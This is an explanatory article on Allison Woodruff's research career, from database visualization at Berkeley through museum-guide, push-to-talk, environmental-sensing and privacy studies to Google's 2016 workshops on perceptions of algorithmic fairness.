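# Allison Woodruff's research career, from database visualization to public attitudes to AI

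## Database visualization at Berkeley and studies of conversation at Xerox PARC

Allison Woodruff is an American computer scientist who works in human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use computing systems and how to design them for people. She is a user experience researcher at Google. User experience researchers study users' needs, beliefs and behaviour, usually inside a company, to inform its products. Her research began with software that draws pictures of databases and has since included studies of what the public expects of artificial intelligence. Nearly all of her papers have several authors.

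Woodruff's first degree was in English, at California State University, Chico, and she then took two master's degrees at UC Davis, in linguistics and computer science. The csauthors.net bibliography *Allison Woodruff* lists at least 75 papers between 1991 and 2025, and the first two concern the networks and memory of parallel computers. In 1998 she completed a doctorate in computer science at UC Berkeley under Michael Stonebraker, a database researcher. She worked at Xerox PARC, the company's Palo Alto Research Center in California, from 1998 to 2004, and then at Intel Research Berkeley, where she studied sustainability.

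Woodruff then moved to Google. A 2018 USENIX speaker biography, *Allison Woodruff, User Experience Researcher, Google*, lists her on the company's Security & Privacy team but does not give the year she joined. She probably joined around the start of the 2010s, since her published work turned from environmental subjects to privacy and online reputation between 2011 and 2014.

SIGCHI (2021), the HCI branch of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), elected Woodruff and seven others to its Academy. Its biography credits her as co-author or co-inventor of more than 70 papers and articles and 30 patents, and highlights her research with Orthodox Jewish households and with residents of a low-income community who wanted cleaner air. She was later one of 56 people in the 2024 class of ACM Distinguished Members. ACM's announcement, *Renowned Computing Society Announces New Class of Distinguished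 Members* (2025), cites her in part for "advancing understanding of how technology affects society".

Some terms from Woodruff's later work need defining first. A qualitative study examines a small number of people in depth and does not estimate how common a view is in a population. In a participatory workshop, people spend several hours learning about a technology, discussing it and proposing designs or policies. Woodruff and her colleagues used such workshops in 2016 to ask about algorithmic fairness, or whether automated systems treat people and groups justly, for example in job ads, search suggestions or maps. Generative AI produces text, images, code, audio or video in response to instructions. Responsible AI is the research and company practice meant to make AI systems fair, safe and accountable.

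### Tioga-2 and DataSplash

Woodruff's doctoral work grew out of a Berkeley project to let people look at a database without writing programs. Stonebraker's group had introduced the first system, Tioga, in 1993 to help scientists manage and visualize data. Users built a visualization by connecting boxes with arrows, where each box represented a processing step. Aiken, Chen and colleagues, including Woodruff, reported on users' experience with Tioga and presented a redesign in *The Tioga-2 Database Visualization Environment* (1995). In Tioga-2, later called DataSplash, people worked directly on the picture with a mouse and saw the effect of each change immediately.

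How DataSplash worked matters for both halves of the dissertation. *DataSplash* (Olston, Woodruff and colleagues, 1998) describes an interface like a paint program with a database table attached. The user draws a shape once, and the software repeats it for every row of the table. The user then ties the shape's properties to columns. With a table of US cities, for example, longitude and latitude can set each circle's position, and population can set its radius.

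Users could also pan and zoom in these pictures, and objects changed their appearance as the user zoomed in, which HCI researchers call semantic zoom. A component called the layer manager let users choose how objects looked at each range of heights above the map. Small windows called portals opened from one picture into another, so that each city on a national map could lead to a map of that city.

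DataSplash could also answer queries. In Olston and colleagues' example, one picture shows the US states, dark or light according to the party each had favoured in presidential elections from 1952 to 1992. Another shows the presidential candidates by year, with the winner on top. Dragging the first picture onto the second produces a small map for each candidate of the states that candidate won. A viewer can then see that every traditionally Democratic state voted for Clinton in 1992. The user has performed a join, an operation that matches rows from two database tables, without writing any SQL, the standard query language. Olston and colleagues argue that this is easier than SQL because people can build a question in steps and don't have to know exactly what they want beforehand. They support the argument with worked examples but did not test it in a user trial.

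### Tracing a point back to its source

The dissertation, *Data Lineage and Information Density in Database Visualization*, addresses two problems with visualizations. The first is whether viewers can trust what they see. A point on a chart that seems wrong may be a discovery, or it may result from a faulty instrument or a bug in the processing. To find out, the viewer has to know which source records produced the point, a history known as its lineage.

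For example, a hypothetical chart shows each county's average rainfall for one month. Most counties are near 90 millimetres, but one is at 940. For each county, the program behind the chart discarded readings that failed a quality check and averaged the rest. The viewer wants to click on the odd point and see the readings it came from.

Recording the link between every output and its inputs as the program runs is simple for a handful of counties, but harder for large data sets. A data set with a million points, each computed from ten readings, needs ten million links for a single processing step, and scientific data usually pass through several. Most of those links will never be used, since people ask about only a few unusual points.

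In *Supporting Fine-grained Data Lineage in a Database Visualization Environment*, Woodruff and Stonebraker (1997) proposed computing the link between an output and its inputs when someone asks for it. An inverse function takes an output and returns the inputs that produced it. Some operations, such as converting Fahrenheit to Celsius, have an exact inverse because each output comes from exactly one input. Many operations have no exact inverse. For example, an average of 940 could come from infinitely many sets of readings.

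For those cases the paper introduces a weak inverse, a function that approximates the true set of inputs with either a larger set that contains it or a smaller set inside it. A verification function then refines the approximation by checking candidates against the data.

In the rainfall case, the weak inverse can use the location alone. It returns every reading from the county, say twelve, including two that the program had discarded. The verification function applies the quality check again and removes those two. Of the ten remaining readings, nine are 90 millimetres and one is 8,590, so the total is 9,400 and the average is 940. The viewer can now see that somebody probably left the decimal point out of 85.90.

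An approximate set that is too large certainly contains the faulty record, but the user may have to search for it. One that is too small contains only real contributors and may omit the faulty record, so a user who does not know which kind is on the screen could draw the wrong conclusion from a list of good readings.

The method requires someone who understands each processing function to supply its inverse or weak inverse, which may be hard to do well for a complicated program. But it covers functions that users write themselves, where the ordinary rules of database queries offer little help. Computing lineage on request also makes users wait. Some later systems that work on request rerun the original query with extra bookkeeping, which can take hundreds of times as long as the query did.

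Sixteen years later, Stonebraker returned to the problem of how to balance recording links in advance against computing them later. In *SubZero*, Wu, Madden and Stonebraker (2013) built a lineage system for scientific databases and tested it on benchmarks from astronomy and genomics. Their techniques made lineage queries up to ten times faster, with substantially less effect on running time and storage.

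### Keeping the amount on the screen constant

The other problem the dissertation addresses appears when a user zooms out. The screen stays the same size while the area it covers grows, so more objects crowd into the same space. Zooming in can leave the screen almost empty. Earlier studies had linked both clutter and sparsity to poorer user performance and less attractive displays.

Map-makers have long left out detail on maps that cover larger areas, so a world map omits villages that a road atlas names. Woodruff and her colleagues adopted the cartographic Principle of Constant Information Density, the principle that the amount of information in a display should stay the same as the user pans and zooms. Their software for applying it, the Visual Information Density Adjuster (VIDA), was an addition to DataSplash.

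Suppose density means the number of marks on a screen of fixed size. If a close view of a region shows 20 cities, each with a dot, a name, a population figure and a small bar chart, the screen has 80 marks.

The user now zooms out until the screen covers twice the distance in each direction. The area is four times as large, so if cities are evenly spread, it contains 80 of them. With four marks per city, the screen would hold 320 marks. If each city keeps only its dot, the total is 80 marks again.

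At ten times the original distance, the map covers a hundred times the area and 2,000 cities. Even without labels, 2,000 dots would be too dense, so the map has to drop cities too. Showing only the 80 largest restores the original density.

In general, if the user zooms out by a factor of *k*, the number of cities in view grows by a factor of *k*². To keep the density constant, the number of marks per city multiplied by the share of cities shown must fall by the same factor. When *k* is two, going from four marks per city to one is enough. When *k* is ten, the product must fall by a factor of 100, which can be done by going from four marks to one and showing only one city in 25 (4 × 25 = 100).

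VIDA at first left these choices to the person building the visualization and helped that person keep the density of the whole screen constant across heights. But because cities cluster, a map of the United States with a reasonable overall density can still be illegible along the East Coast and bare in Nevada. Woodruff, Landay and Stonebraker (1998), in *Constant Density Visualizations of Non-Uniform Distributions of Data*, addressed this by dividing the display into smaller parts. The user states constraints on how objects may appear, and the software applies them to each part separately until that part meets a target density.

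In the middle view, one quarter of the screen contains 65 of the 80 cities, and the other three contain five each. Drawing a dot for every city puts 65 of the 80 marks in one quarter. A target of 20 marks per quarter keeps the total at 80 but spreads the marks evenly. The three sparse quarters have room for all four marks on each of their cities, while the crowded quarter shows dots for its 20 largest cities and omits the other 45.

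This makes every part of the screen readable, but an evenly filled display hides how unevenly cities are spread across the country. A small town in an empty region may get a bar chart while a larger one near the coast disappears. The method helps someone looking for a particular city more than someone who wants to see at a glance where the cities are.

### From displays to listeners

At PARC, Woodruff continued to work on display problems for a while. In papers from 2001 and 2002, she and her colleagues compared text summaries, plain thumbnails and enhanced thumbnails as ways to present web pages to people doing search tasks. A plain thumbnail is a reduced image of the page that preserves the layout but makes most of the words too small to read. An enhanced thumbnail adds legible text to that image. The problem resembles the one in the density work, since a page of search results has little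 room for each item.

The larger change was in what she observed. The main project of these years took place in a country house. Other papers from the period include *Ears and hair: what headsets will people wear?* (2002).

The project began with the observation that many people visit museums with a companion, and that for many of them, especially infrequent visitors, the shared outing matters more than learning. But the usual ways of presenting information interfere with conversation. Two people with separate audio guides, for example, each listen alone. *Conversation Analysis and the User Experience* (2004) describes the aim as an electronic guidebook that would help rather than hinder interaction between visitors.

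The site was Filoli, a Georgian Revival house in Woodside, California. Visitors carried a handheld computer that let them choose descriptions of things in the room. The first prototype offered each description as text or as audio, played through headphones or a speaker. *The Guidebook, the Friend, and the Room* (2001) describes a trial in October 2000, on a day when the house was closed to the public, with seven pairs of people from the PARC community and their friends or relatives. Participants' ages ranged from 7 to over 60, and one pair was a grandmother and her 7-year-old granddaughter. The pairs saw the first rooms with a paper guidebook and a human guide at hand, then spent about 20 to 30 minutes in the next two rooms with the handheld.

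Wireless microphones recorded what the visitors said, a camera in the corner of each room filmed them, and the devices logged every action. The researchers then interviewed the visitors. They could use the recordings and logs to match a remark to the description that had just played and to where the two people were standing.

A speaker lets companions hear the same thing, but several speakers in one public room would soon disturb everyone. The second prototype, Sotto Voce, let companions share audio without that noise. Paul Aoki, Rebecca Grinter, Amy Hurst, Margaret Szymanski, James Thornton and Woodruff presented it in 2002. Each visitor always heard the descriptions he or she had chosen, and could also hear what the companion's guidebook was playing, which the team called eavesdropping. A volume control let visitors turn the companion's audio down to listen alone or up to follow along.

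*Practical Strategies for Integrating a Conversation Analyst in an Iterative Design Process* (2002) lists the three studies at Filoli together:

| Study | Audio | Visitors | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, October 2000 | Choice of text, headphones or speaker | 14, from the PARC community | Private visit |
| 2, July 2001 | Eavesdropping | 12, from the PARC community | Private visit |
| 3 | Eavesdropping | 47 | Public visit |

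As the title of that paper implies, the team included a specialist in conversation analysis, a method that examines recordings of talk for fine details such as who speaks when, how long a pause lasts, and what a remark responds to. The method suited the question because visitors can say in an interview whether they enjoyed a guidebook, but are unlikely to remember whether a description led them to start talking to their companion.

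*Eavesdropping on Electronic Guidebooks* (2002) compares the visits with sound played aloud to those with eavesdropping, and concludes that eavesdropping gave visitors more social and interactive resources for learning. When eavesdropping, the two people shared the sound and could talk about it.

The first two studies match fairly well, since both took pairs from the same community through the house on private visits, but they involved only 26 people. The third added 47 people on a public visit, which answers the suspicion that only people close to the laboratory liked the device. However, it had no group using speakers, so it cannot separate the effect of eavesdropping from the effect of a different crowd. All three studies took place in one house. They examined how visitors interacted with each other during the tour, so they do not show whether people remembered more about Filoli afterwards.

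### Push-to-talk

The team's next project also concerned shared sound, this time among friends who were apart. Aoki, Woodruff and their colleagues were designing a mobile system for conversation within close social groups, especially groups of young adults, who talk to each other a great deal and highly value doing so. To learn how such people might use it, Woodruff and Aoki studied an existing service from the US carrier Nextel, which sold mobile phones that also worked as two-way radios. The user held down a button to speak and released it to listen, and only one person could talk at a time.

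*How Push-To-Talk Makes Talk Less Pushy* (2003) reports a qualitative study of college-age users of push-to-talk cellular radios. The authors knew of no earlier published study of these radios, and they describe their own as lightweight and exploratory, "fieldwork for design". The paper argues that the radios made talking less of a commitment. A telephone call opens with a greeting, requires both people's attention and has to be brought to a proper end. A radio message required much less. The receiver could answer at once, later or not at all, and an exchange could continue in short bursts with long gaps. People were used to such gaps in text messages but did not expect them in speech.

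*Media Affordances of a Mobile Push-To-Talk Communication Service* (2003) compares the same observations with a theory of communication by Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan. Their 1991 framework describes a medium by the constraints it places on its users, such as whether they can hear each other, whether messages arrive immediately, whether both people can send at the same time, and whether either can go back over what the other said. By these criteria, push-to-talk differs from instant messaging in important ways, most obviously because typed messages stay on the screen and spoken ones vanish. The young people nevertheless used their radios much as they used instant messaging. The theory explained some of what Woodruff and Aoki saw, but a designer relying on it alone would have expected something closer to a telephone call.

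## Sustainability research at Intel and privacy research at Google

Woodruff and Aoki had studied Nextel's customers to learn what a future mobile system should do. At Intel Research Berkeley, Woodruff used the same approach in people's homes. After a 2007 study of how Orthodox Jewish families use home automation on the Sabbath, she studied households that had changed how they lived for environmental reasons.

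### Green households

With Jay Hasbrouck of Intel and Sally Augustin of the firm PlaceCoach, Woodruff interviewed people in 35 US households that had made significant changes to their homes and habits to be more environmentally responsible. *A Bright Green Perspective on Sustainable Choices* (2008), their paper on the study, aimed to inform the design of sustainable technologies. Its abstract, reprinted in Experientia's *CHI 2008*, a selection of papers from that year's main HCI conference, describes motives ranging from care for the Earth to frugal minimalism. This range makes a designer's job harder, because a display of household carbon emissions might appeal to someone who worries about the climate, but a minimalist who wants to own fewer things is likely to be reluctant to buy any new device.

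Intel's interest was partly commercial. In *Bright Green*, an Intel poster about the study, Hasbrouck and Woodruff called the participants "lead adopters" whose needs and purchases might foreshadow those of a much larger market. Some participants apparently took pride in how their homes looked to others. Jane, from Portland, Oregon, quoted a friend's line about people who doubt you: "if they don't think you're cool, wait until they see your house." The market forecast was a guess, because every household in the study was already committed to green living and the interviews could not show what would persuade anyone else.

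Woodruff saw household choices as only part of the subject. DiSalvo et al. (2010), in a survey of HCI research on sustainability, cite an article in which she and Jennifer Mankoff listed the field's core challenges. These included informing people's personal choices and monitoring the state of the physical world, which was the subject of her next project.

### Air quality and the street sweepers

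In *A Vehicle for Research* (Aoki, Honicky et al., 2009), Woodruff and six co-authors asked where technology could help people bring about environmental change through politics. Most HCI research on sustainability at the time tried to change how individuals behaved or how companies designed particular products. The team was working on Common Sense, a project that built portable air-quality sensors. They hoped residents would collect readings where they lived and use them to influence regulations and policy.

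The sensor boards could measure carbon monoxide, nitrogen oxides and ozone, and sent each reading with its location to a database by text message. For a first trial, the team mounted the boards on San Francisco's street sweepers. These trucks already covered the city street by street, so a few could map a large area. They were also a hard test for the equipment, partly because their own exhaust might affect the readings.

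The sweepers also gave the researchers something concrete to discuss and some standing with people who might otherwise have ignored them, which explains the paper's title. Over seven months in 2008, the team formally interviewed 14 people who had a part in air-quality decisions and spoke informally with about 30 more. They included city and state officials, physicians, activists and lung cancer survivors. The researchers also attended public meetings, visited a monitoring station and held a workshop for about 20 people.

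They found that people already disagreed about how to measure air quality. The regional regulator, known as the Air District, had one monitoring site in San Francisco and 30 elsewhere in the Bay Area. Regulations required the monitors' air intakes to be high above the ground and well away from highways, so that the readings would represent the whole region. Activists objected that many people live beside highways and are exposed to peaks in pollution that these sites miss. Some of the Air District's atmospheric scientists agreed that there were too few monitors. Technical employees there replied that only highly accurate equipment in representative places gave trustworthy results.

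Several participants did not want the extra data that cheap mobile sensors could provide. Some had already decided what was causing the pollution. Others had moved on to demanding repairs, and one activist recalled an ally's advice: "Forget the monitoring. We're going for the solution." Participants who did want measurements had to persuade officials to accept them. One community group had run its first tests with devices from Home Depot, a hardware chain, and was told that this was "not good science".

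The sensors also did not always detect the pollutants that people cared about. Small gas sensors were easy to buy, so researchers and artists tended to measure gases, while some activists were mainly concerned about airborne particles. And participants had seen researchers before. "A thousand PhDs have come through here," said the leader of one community group, who complained that nothing on the street had changed.

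Based on their interviews, Aoki and colleagues argue that a sensing system should connect its readings to something people can do, for example by putting a way to contact policy makers next to the map. The interviews could not show whether readings from the street sweepers would change a decision, and the Bay Area's long history of environmental activism may make it an unusually favourable place to try such a system.

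Woodruff returned to this work after she moved to Google. Aoki, Woodruff and colleagues (2017), in *Environmental Protection and Agency*, brought together four linked studies of why and how people take part in sensing. The first has the same dates and number of interviews as the 2008 fieldwork, so the two papers are not independent evidence. For the other three, the researchers worked with the Environmental Indicators Project, a local environmental justice group known for its surveys of diesel trucks in residential neighbourhoods.

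In one of these studies, about ten residents used the Common Sense gas sensors for four months in 2009 and only had to recharge them at night. But the group was mainly concerned about particles, so the next study used professional particle monitors instead. About 20 residents used these on and off for two years, and had to calibrate them and keep records. Another study involved students.

The paper connects people's reasons for taking part in citizen science with whose goals a project serves. In the Audubon Christmas Bird Count, hobbyists gather observations that professional scientists analyse. Residents who measure truck fumes do so to change conditions where they live. A system designed to collect as many readings as possible from people with as little training as possible may suit the scientists but give the residents very little. The paper concludes that the common view of citizen science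 as a "win-win" for citizens and science may be overstated.

### Whether privacy attitudes predict choices

At Google, Woodruff studied people whose data companies were collecting, whereas the people in the sensing projects had collected data for their own purposes. She also examined how people manage their reputations online, in a 2014 qualitative study whose title, *Necessary, Unpleasant, and Disempowering*, describes how participants saw the task.

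Another project that year tested a well-known way of sorting people by their attitudes to privacy. Alan Westin, a pioneer of privacy research, ran more than thirty surveys between 1978 and 2004. The index he introduced in 1995 asks how strongly people agree with three statements:

- Consumers have lost control over how companies collect and use their personal information.
- Most businesses handle that information properly.
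- Existing laws and practices protect consumers' privacy reasonably well.

An answer counts as privacy-concerned if the respondent agrees that consumers have lost control, disagrees that businesses behave well, or disagrees that the law protects people. Someone who gives three concerned answers is a "privacy fundamentalist", someone who gives none is "privacy unconcerned", and everyone else is a "privacy pragmatist".

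The three statements allow eight combinations of concerned and unconcerned answers, and six of them make a person a pragmatist. A 2002 report on Westin's surveys describes pragmatists as people who weigh the pros and cons of sharing information before deciding, but none of the three statements is about weighing pros and cons.

The categories mattered because the United States regulates privacy through notice and choice, an approach in which consumers are supposed to read privacy policies and pick the services that suit them. Public Citizen's *Hoofnagle & Urban Reexamine Alan Westin's Privacy Classifications of Consumers* reproduces the abstract of a 2014 law review article that describes Westin's scheme as a longstanding model for predicting what such consumers prefer.

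Earlier studies had failed to find a robust link between Westin's privacy categories and what people did or intended to do. In *Would a privacy fundamentalist sell their DNA for $1000*, Woodruff, Pihur and colleagues (2014) considered a possible explanation, that general attitudes predict little when a choice is abstract but begin to matter once people know its consequences.

The researchers recruited US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Participants first completed questionnaires on privacy and personality. At least a week later, 884 of them read three scenarios each, chosen at random from 20, and rated on a five-point scale how likely they would be to disclose the information.

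In the scenario that gave the paper its title, a marketing company offers $1,000 and free genetic testing in exchange for the rights to all of a person's present and future medical records. Participants answered once without knowing the consequences. They then saw three possible outcomes, such as the records helping to cure a deadly disease or causing the participant to lose a job, and answered again for each as if it were the only result.

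By Westin's rules, about 49% of the participants were fundamentalists, 40% pragmatists and 10% unconcerned. The three groups did not differ significantly on any of the 20 scenarios, although the categories imply that fundamentalists should be the most reluctant to disclose. On average, the categories accounted for only 2% of the variation in answers. Knowing the consequences made no significant difference either. The researchers found no significant difference between the groups on any of the 74 outcomes they compared.

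These results depend on a correction for the number of comparisons. With 74 tests at the usual 5% threshold, about four would look significant by chance, so Woodruff and colleagues applied a stricter threshold. At least nine passed the usual one, so some weak correlations may exist. The study could also easily have missed a modest difference, because an average of 128 people answered each scenario and only about 13 of them would have been unconcerned. Woodruff and colleagues acknowledge that failing to find a correlation does not prove there is none. Still, a scheme that explains so little of the variation does little to predict what a particular person will do.

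People's views of the particular situation predicted their willingness to disclose better than their category did. Participants were less willing when they thought a scenario risky and more willing when they thought it would benefit them. In a separate survey of 6,000 people, respondents' categories depended partly on which company the statements brought to mind. When the statements referred to companies in general, 37% of respondents were fundamentalists and 5% were unconcerned. When they named Amazon, 18% were fundamentalists and 25% were unconcerned.

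These findings all concern hypothetical choices, and neither survey used a representative sample of Americans. Four of the six authors worked at Google and two at Carnegie Mellon University. They advised against using Westin's categories to predict people's intentions, but said the categories might still capture something deeper about how people value privacy.

### What people think companies can infer

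Notice and choice also assumes that people know what a company could learn from the information they give it. By the mid-2010s, much of what companies knew about people came from inference. If a million people have rated films on a website and half have stated their gender, software can find patterns linking ratings to gender in that half and use them to guess the gender of the rest. Many weak clues add up, so no single film has to be a strong one. Researchers had used similar methods to infer people's religion from their searches and their sexual orientation from what they liked on social media.

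In *Intuitions, Analytics, and Killing Ants* (2016), Warshaw, Taft and Woodruff examined what people outside the industry believed about such inferences. In the summer of 2015, they interviewed 21 adults in the San Francisco Bay Area with a high school education and no further qualification. Participants described what they would do online that day and what they thought companies would try to infer from it. Each session also included a short lesson on inference, but the paper mainly reports what participants believed before the lesson.

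Few participants thought companies could make the deeply personal inferences that machine learning had made routine. Participants' other beliefs fell into two clusters with surprisingly little overlap.

Eight participants thought that companies worked roughly as market researchers had decades earlier. A company would ask people for their age, income or ethnicity, or look them up in public records, and an employee would draw an obvious conclusion. Some of these participants believed that keeping a fact to oneself was enough to keep it private. One thought that companies would not bother with people who declined to answer because there were so many other customers, and compared this to killing 9,000 ants out of 10,000 and not worrying about the rest. The paper takes its title from this remark.

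Another eleven participants knew that companies track what people click, watch and buy, and that computers process that data. They were more confident than the first eight, including when they were wrong. One believed companies could not collect data about him unless he signed in to an account. Several thought human analysts checked the computer's guesses about each person. The remaining two of the 21 believed companies could not or would not collect data about individuals at all.

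The participants who pictured market research often described what companies did as stereotyping, and they objected to it on moral grounds. One said companies were "rounding them up like cattle". The participants who pictured data mining were more likely to describe trading some privacy for a service they wanted.

Warshaw and colleagues link this difference to class and ethnicity. Almost everyone with a household income above $45,000 was in the data-mining cluster, and seven of the eleven people in that cluster identified as white, compared with three of the eight in the other. These groups are too small to show a pattern in the wider population. The researchers suggest that people who have faced discrimination in shops may reasonably suspect the same of an opaque online system. They also point out that everyone on their team was white and had been to college, so they may have missed things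 that a more diverse group would have noticed.

The paper argues that digital literacy now requires more than knowing how to use a device, and proposes adding "inference literacy", a basic understanding of how companies draw conclusions from data. It recommends education as well as openness from companies, but warns that openness alone puts a heavy burden on users, since some of the systems that draw these conclusions are opaque even to their builders.

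Of Woodruff's papers, this one most clearly documents her move from privacy to algorithmic fairness. The researchers had set out to ask what people knew about their data, and many of the answers were about whether companies treated people justly. Woodruff and other colleagues held workshops on that subject the following year. The interviews probably helped prompt the workshops, but this is an inference from the dates and the shared subject.

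### A risk framework for digital identification

Woodruff later worked on a ten-country survey on AI and privacy, but she also continued to study privacy in its own right. *A Risk Assessment Framework for Digital Identification Systems* (Woodruff, Drewry and colleagues, 2025) covers technologies such as driver's licences on phones, digital vaccination cards and face recognition. Such systems can reveal less than a paper document does. A customer who shows a driver's licence in a bar also shows a home address, whereas a phone could display only a photograph and proof of age. But digital identification systems can also make it easier to follow people from place to place.

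The study's four authors, all experts at Google, compiled a casebook of 37 real and fictional identification products. Without outside participants, they separately scored each product on how risky it was and on whether a technology company should build it, then met to discuss their differences. Most of the disagreements arose because the reviewers had different priorities or because one of them had missed a risk. That even specialists missed risks is a fair argument for a checklist.

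The authors drew 22 risk factors from the cases and arranged them in five groups. Each factor contrasts a lower-risk choice with a higher-risk one.

| Group | Factors | A lower-risk choice | A higher-risk choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level approach | 4 | Use face recognition with other credentials to guard a high-security area | Use palm prints for shop payments when a card would do |
| Desirable properties | 3 | Show only whether vaccinations are up to date | Show the person's name and the date and place of each vaccination |
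| Recommended techniques | 6 | Recognize the owner's face on the phone itself | Store customers' palm prints on a server |
| Undesirable technical consequences | 3 | Use a data set that already exists | Create a new database of biometric data |
| Societal impact | 6 | Identify people only in very large financial transactions | Contact a government system whenever anyone shows an ID |

The paper's main worked example is a system in which refugees scan their irises to receive food and cash. The scans are quick, work for people without a phone or other device, and make it harder to register twice for extra benefits. A reviewer using the framework would go through all 22 factors, but the paper discusses three that stand out.

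The paper questions whether the system needs biometrics at all, since a simple code might work well enough at less risk. The system also probably creates a new database of irises. Its records describe a vulnerable population and, unlike a code that can be replaced if stolen, stay valid for life, so a leak or a hostile government could do lasting harm. Refugee advocates had raised concerns about surveillance, personal safety and consent, and the paper recommends a thorough assessment of the system's likely effects on human rights.

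The example also shows how much the framework leaves to its users' judgment. For many products, the authors recommend letting a person's own phone check a fingerprint or face and then send the service something other than the biometric data, which never leave the phone, but this is little help to a refugee without a phone. The paper does not score the iris system or say whether anyone should build it. Reviewers still have to weigh convenience and fraud prevention against the dangers of the database.

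The authors firmly advise against putting speed first in this field. Technology companies often release a product early and improve it in response to what happens, but a later version cannot retrieve personal data that have already leaked.

Woodruff and colleagues tried the framework on ten product reviews at Google. They worked through two in detail, revised the framework after comments from nine experts, and then used it on eight more with about 20 colleagues from fields such as law, security and human rights. They found it "robust and helpful", but they were judging their own tool and tested it only at Google. The paper does not name the products, report whether any review changed a product, or compare the reviews with others done without the framework. It also offers no evidence that the method would work for a refugee agency or a small company with no human rights staff.

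## The 2016 workshops on algorithmic fairness

In the summer of 2016, a year after the interviews about inference, Woodruff and three colleagues began asking people directly about algorithmic fairness. By then researchers and journalists had documented many cases of online systems favouring some groups over others. On Airbnb, for example, hosts were 16% less likely to accept guests with distinctively African American names than otherwise identical guests with distinctively white names.

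Woodruff, Fox and colleagues (2018), in *A Qualitative Exploration of Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness*, found very little research on what the people likely to suffer from algorithmic systems thought of them. Grgić-Hlača, Redmiles and colleagues (2018), in *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, similarly noted that most work on algorithmic fairness prescribed how algorithms should make fair decisions. They instead surveyed how people judge the fairness of software that predicts whether someone will commit another crime.

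### Participants and scenarios

The researchers recruited 44 adults in the San Francisco Bay Area through a national recruitment firm and divided them among five workshops. Two workshops were for people on low incomes, one was for Black women, one for Black and mixed-race men and women, and one for Hispanic or Latinx men and women. People in the low-income workshops had no college degree and came from households that earned less than their county's living wage. The 44 participants included a line cook, a retail manager, a public transport driver and a prison officer.

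The researchers estimate that the groups they recruited from make up 40% to 50% of the US population. They acknowledge that 44 people from one region cannot statistically represent those groups. The study also had no participants from more privileged groups, so it cannot show which views were particular to its participants.

Each workshop lasted five hours and took place at a Google site with 6 to 11 participants. Two researchers led the discussion, and a visual anthropologist documented it. Each session opened with an icebreaker about discrimination and privilege, inspired by an exercise from the anti-racism scholar Peggy McIntosh. The researchers then briefly explained what algorithms are and how they can be unfair.

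The researchers used the term "algorithmic discrimination" with participants instead of "algorithmic fairness", because their experience at Google suggested that people may take "fairness" too narrowly, to mean equality and not justice. They acknowledge that this wording and the choice of scenarios may have influenced the answers. The icebreaker may have too, because participants talked about discrimination before the researchers explained algorithms, making them more likely to connect the two.

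Most of the day went on three scenarios:

- A man who visits a newspaper's website sees ads for high-paying jobs. A woman who visits the same site sees ads for low-wage work.
- A search engine suggests ways to finish a query as the user types, and its suggestions seem to stereotype Black men and children as criminals.
- An online map with restaurant reviews leaves out businesses in neighbourhoods with high crime rates.

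The job ads came from a real experiment that sent simulated readers to the Times of India website. The simulated men saw ads for executive career coaching more often than the simulated women did. A woman shown fewer of these ads would probably never know what she had missed, but anyone who types the query can see an insulting search suggestion. Participants reacted very differently to visible and invisible harms.

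The group first discussed each case, and the researchers sometimes complicated it by suggesting different causes. Participants then spent ten minutes alone deciding how they would respond if they were in charge at a technology company. They could write, draw or perform their ideas, which the group then compared. Some said that taking the role of decision-maker was empowering.

The researchers later interviewed 11 participants for about an hour each. They chose people who had seemed especially engaged in the workshops, which probably gave more weight to those with strong views. All the workshops and interviews took place between July and September.

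### What participants said

Most participants had not heard of algorithmic unfairness, but most had extensive experience of discrimination. They described police stopping them for "driving while Black", shop staff following them around, and employers treating them unfairly. One recalled being on the way to preschool when police stopped the family's car, whose registration was overdue, and took their mother to jail. Others talked about neighbourhoods without grocery stores and homes close to pollution, the problem Woodruff had studied with residents a few years earlier.

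Once participants understood the idea, a few realized they had encountered it before. Some had turned off their phones' location history to avoid racial profiling. One participant, who constantly saw ads for low-income loans and credit cards but never for a house or a boat, concluded that "they've already labeled me as the low income person".

Participants objected strongly to ads and information chosen for them because of their race, sex or income. They objected just as much when a company based the choice on the online behaviour of similar people. "It's not accurate if you're just basing it on a group," one said. Another paper at the same conference, *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* by Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), took its title from a similar complaint. It examined perceptions of justice in algorithmic decisions.

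Many participants were angry about unfair algorithms but thought that algorithms were simple and had little effect. They often proposed manual remedies. Some wanted to remove the algorithm and let users go through the content themselves, and others wanted employees to check it. The people interviewed in 2015 had imagined similar manual work behind the systems that profiled them.

Participants also tended to see a small statistical bias as a natural imperfection that nobody could fix. "It sounds fine to me," said the person who had objected to the loan ads. Many researchers would disagree, because small differences add up. Suppose a website shows a job ad to 50% of the men who visit and 48% of the women. No visitor could notice the gap, but with ten million visitors of each sex, 200,000 fewer women than men would see the ad.

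Participants cared much more about how search engines and social media portrayed people like them. The search scenario upset them most visibly, partly because they thought of their children. One mother did not want her son to look up a Black teenager's name and find the word "thug" beside it. Another participant said anyone who wanted to know whether the boy was a thug should have to type the question. Several people felt the company had made the suggestion, or at least approved it, even if the software had only counted what other users typed.

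When asked who was to blame, participants most often named programmers, the public and the news media. Few thought programmers meant harm. Participants pictured programmers as privileged white men who did not know what life was like for other users, and believed that more diverse hiring would help. Those who blamed the public, including one who said "The problem is us," pointed out that a search engine counts what people look for.

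Hardly anyone raised the causes that technical experts often discuss, such as training data with too few examples of some groups, or software that is less accurate for one group than another. This may reflect the short introduction they had received more than their ability to understand such causes.

The researchers were in a similar position to the programmers that participants had described. All four were white and had been to college, and they acknowledge that a more diverse team might have understood some remarks better. The paper quotes participants at length, so readers can check some of the interpretation, but the researchers chose the quotations.

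Most participants expected technology companies to act, whatever they thought the cause was, and believed the companies could solve many of the problems easily. "They can make the change tonight if they wanted to," one said. Participants wanted search engines to check facts as a good newspaper would and to leave out negative suggestions about individuals, especially minors.

A minority disagreed in particular cases. Some worried about free speech or about censoring reputable news organizations. Others thought users were responsible for what they clicked on, or doubted a company could keep up with every controversy. This last objection is serious because a search engine handles far more queries than its staff could review by hand.

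### Trust and the business argument

Participants who liked a company felt let down when its products repeated a stereotype. One, who had called Google's search engine "almost" a lifeline, said, "It's like, come on, Google. I thought we were better than that." Woodruff and colleagues also report that participants trusted a company much more when they believed it was protecting them from discrimination.

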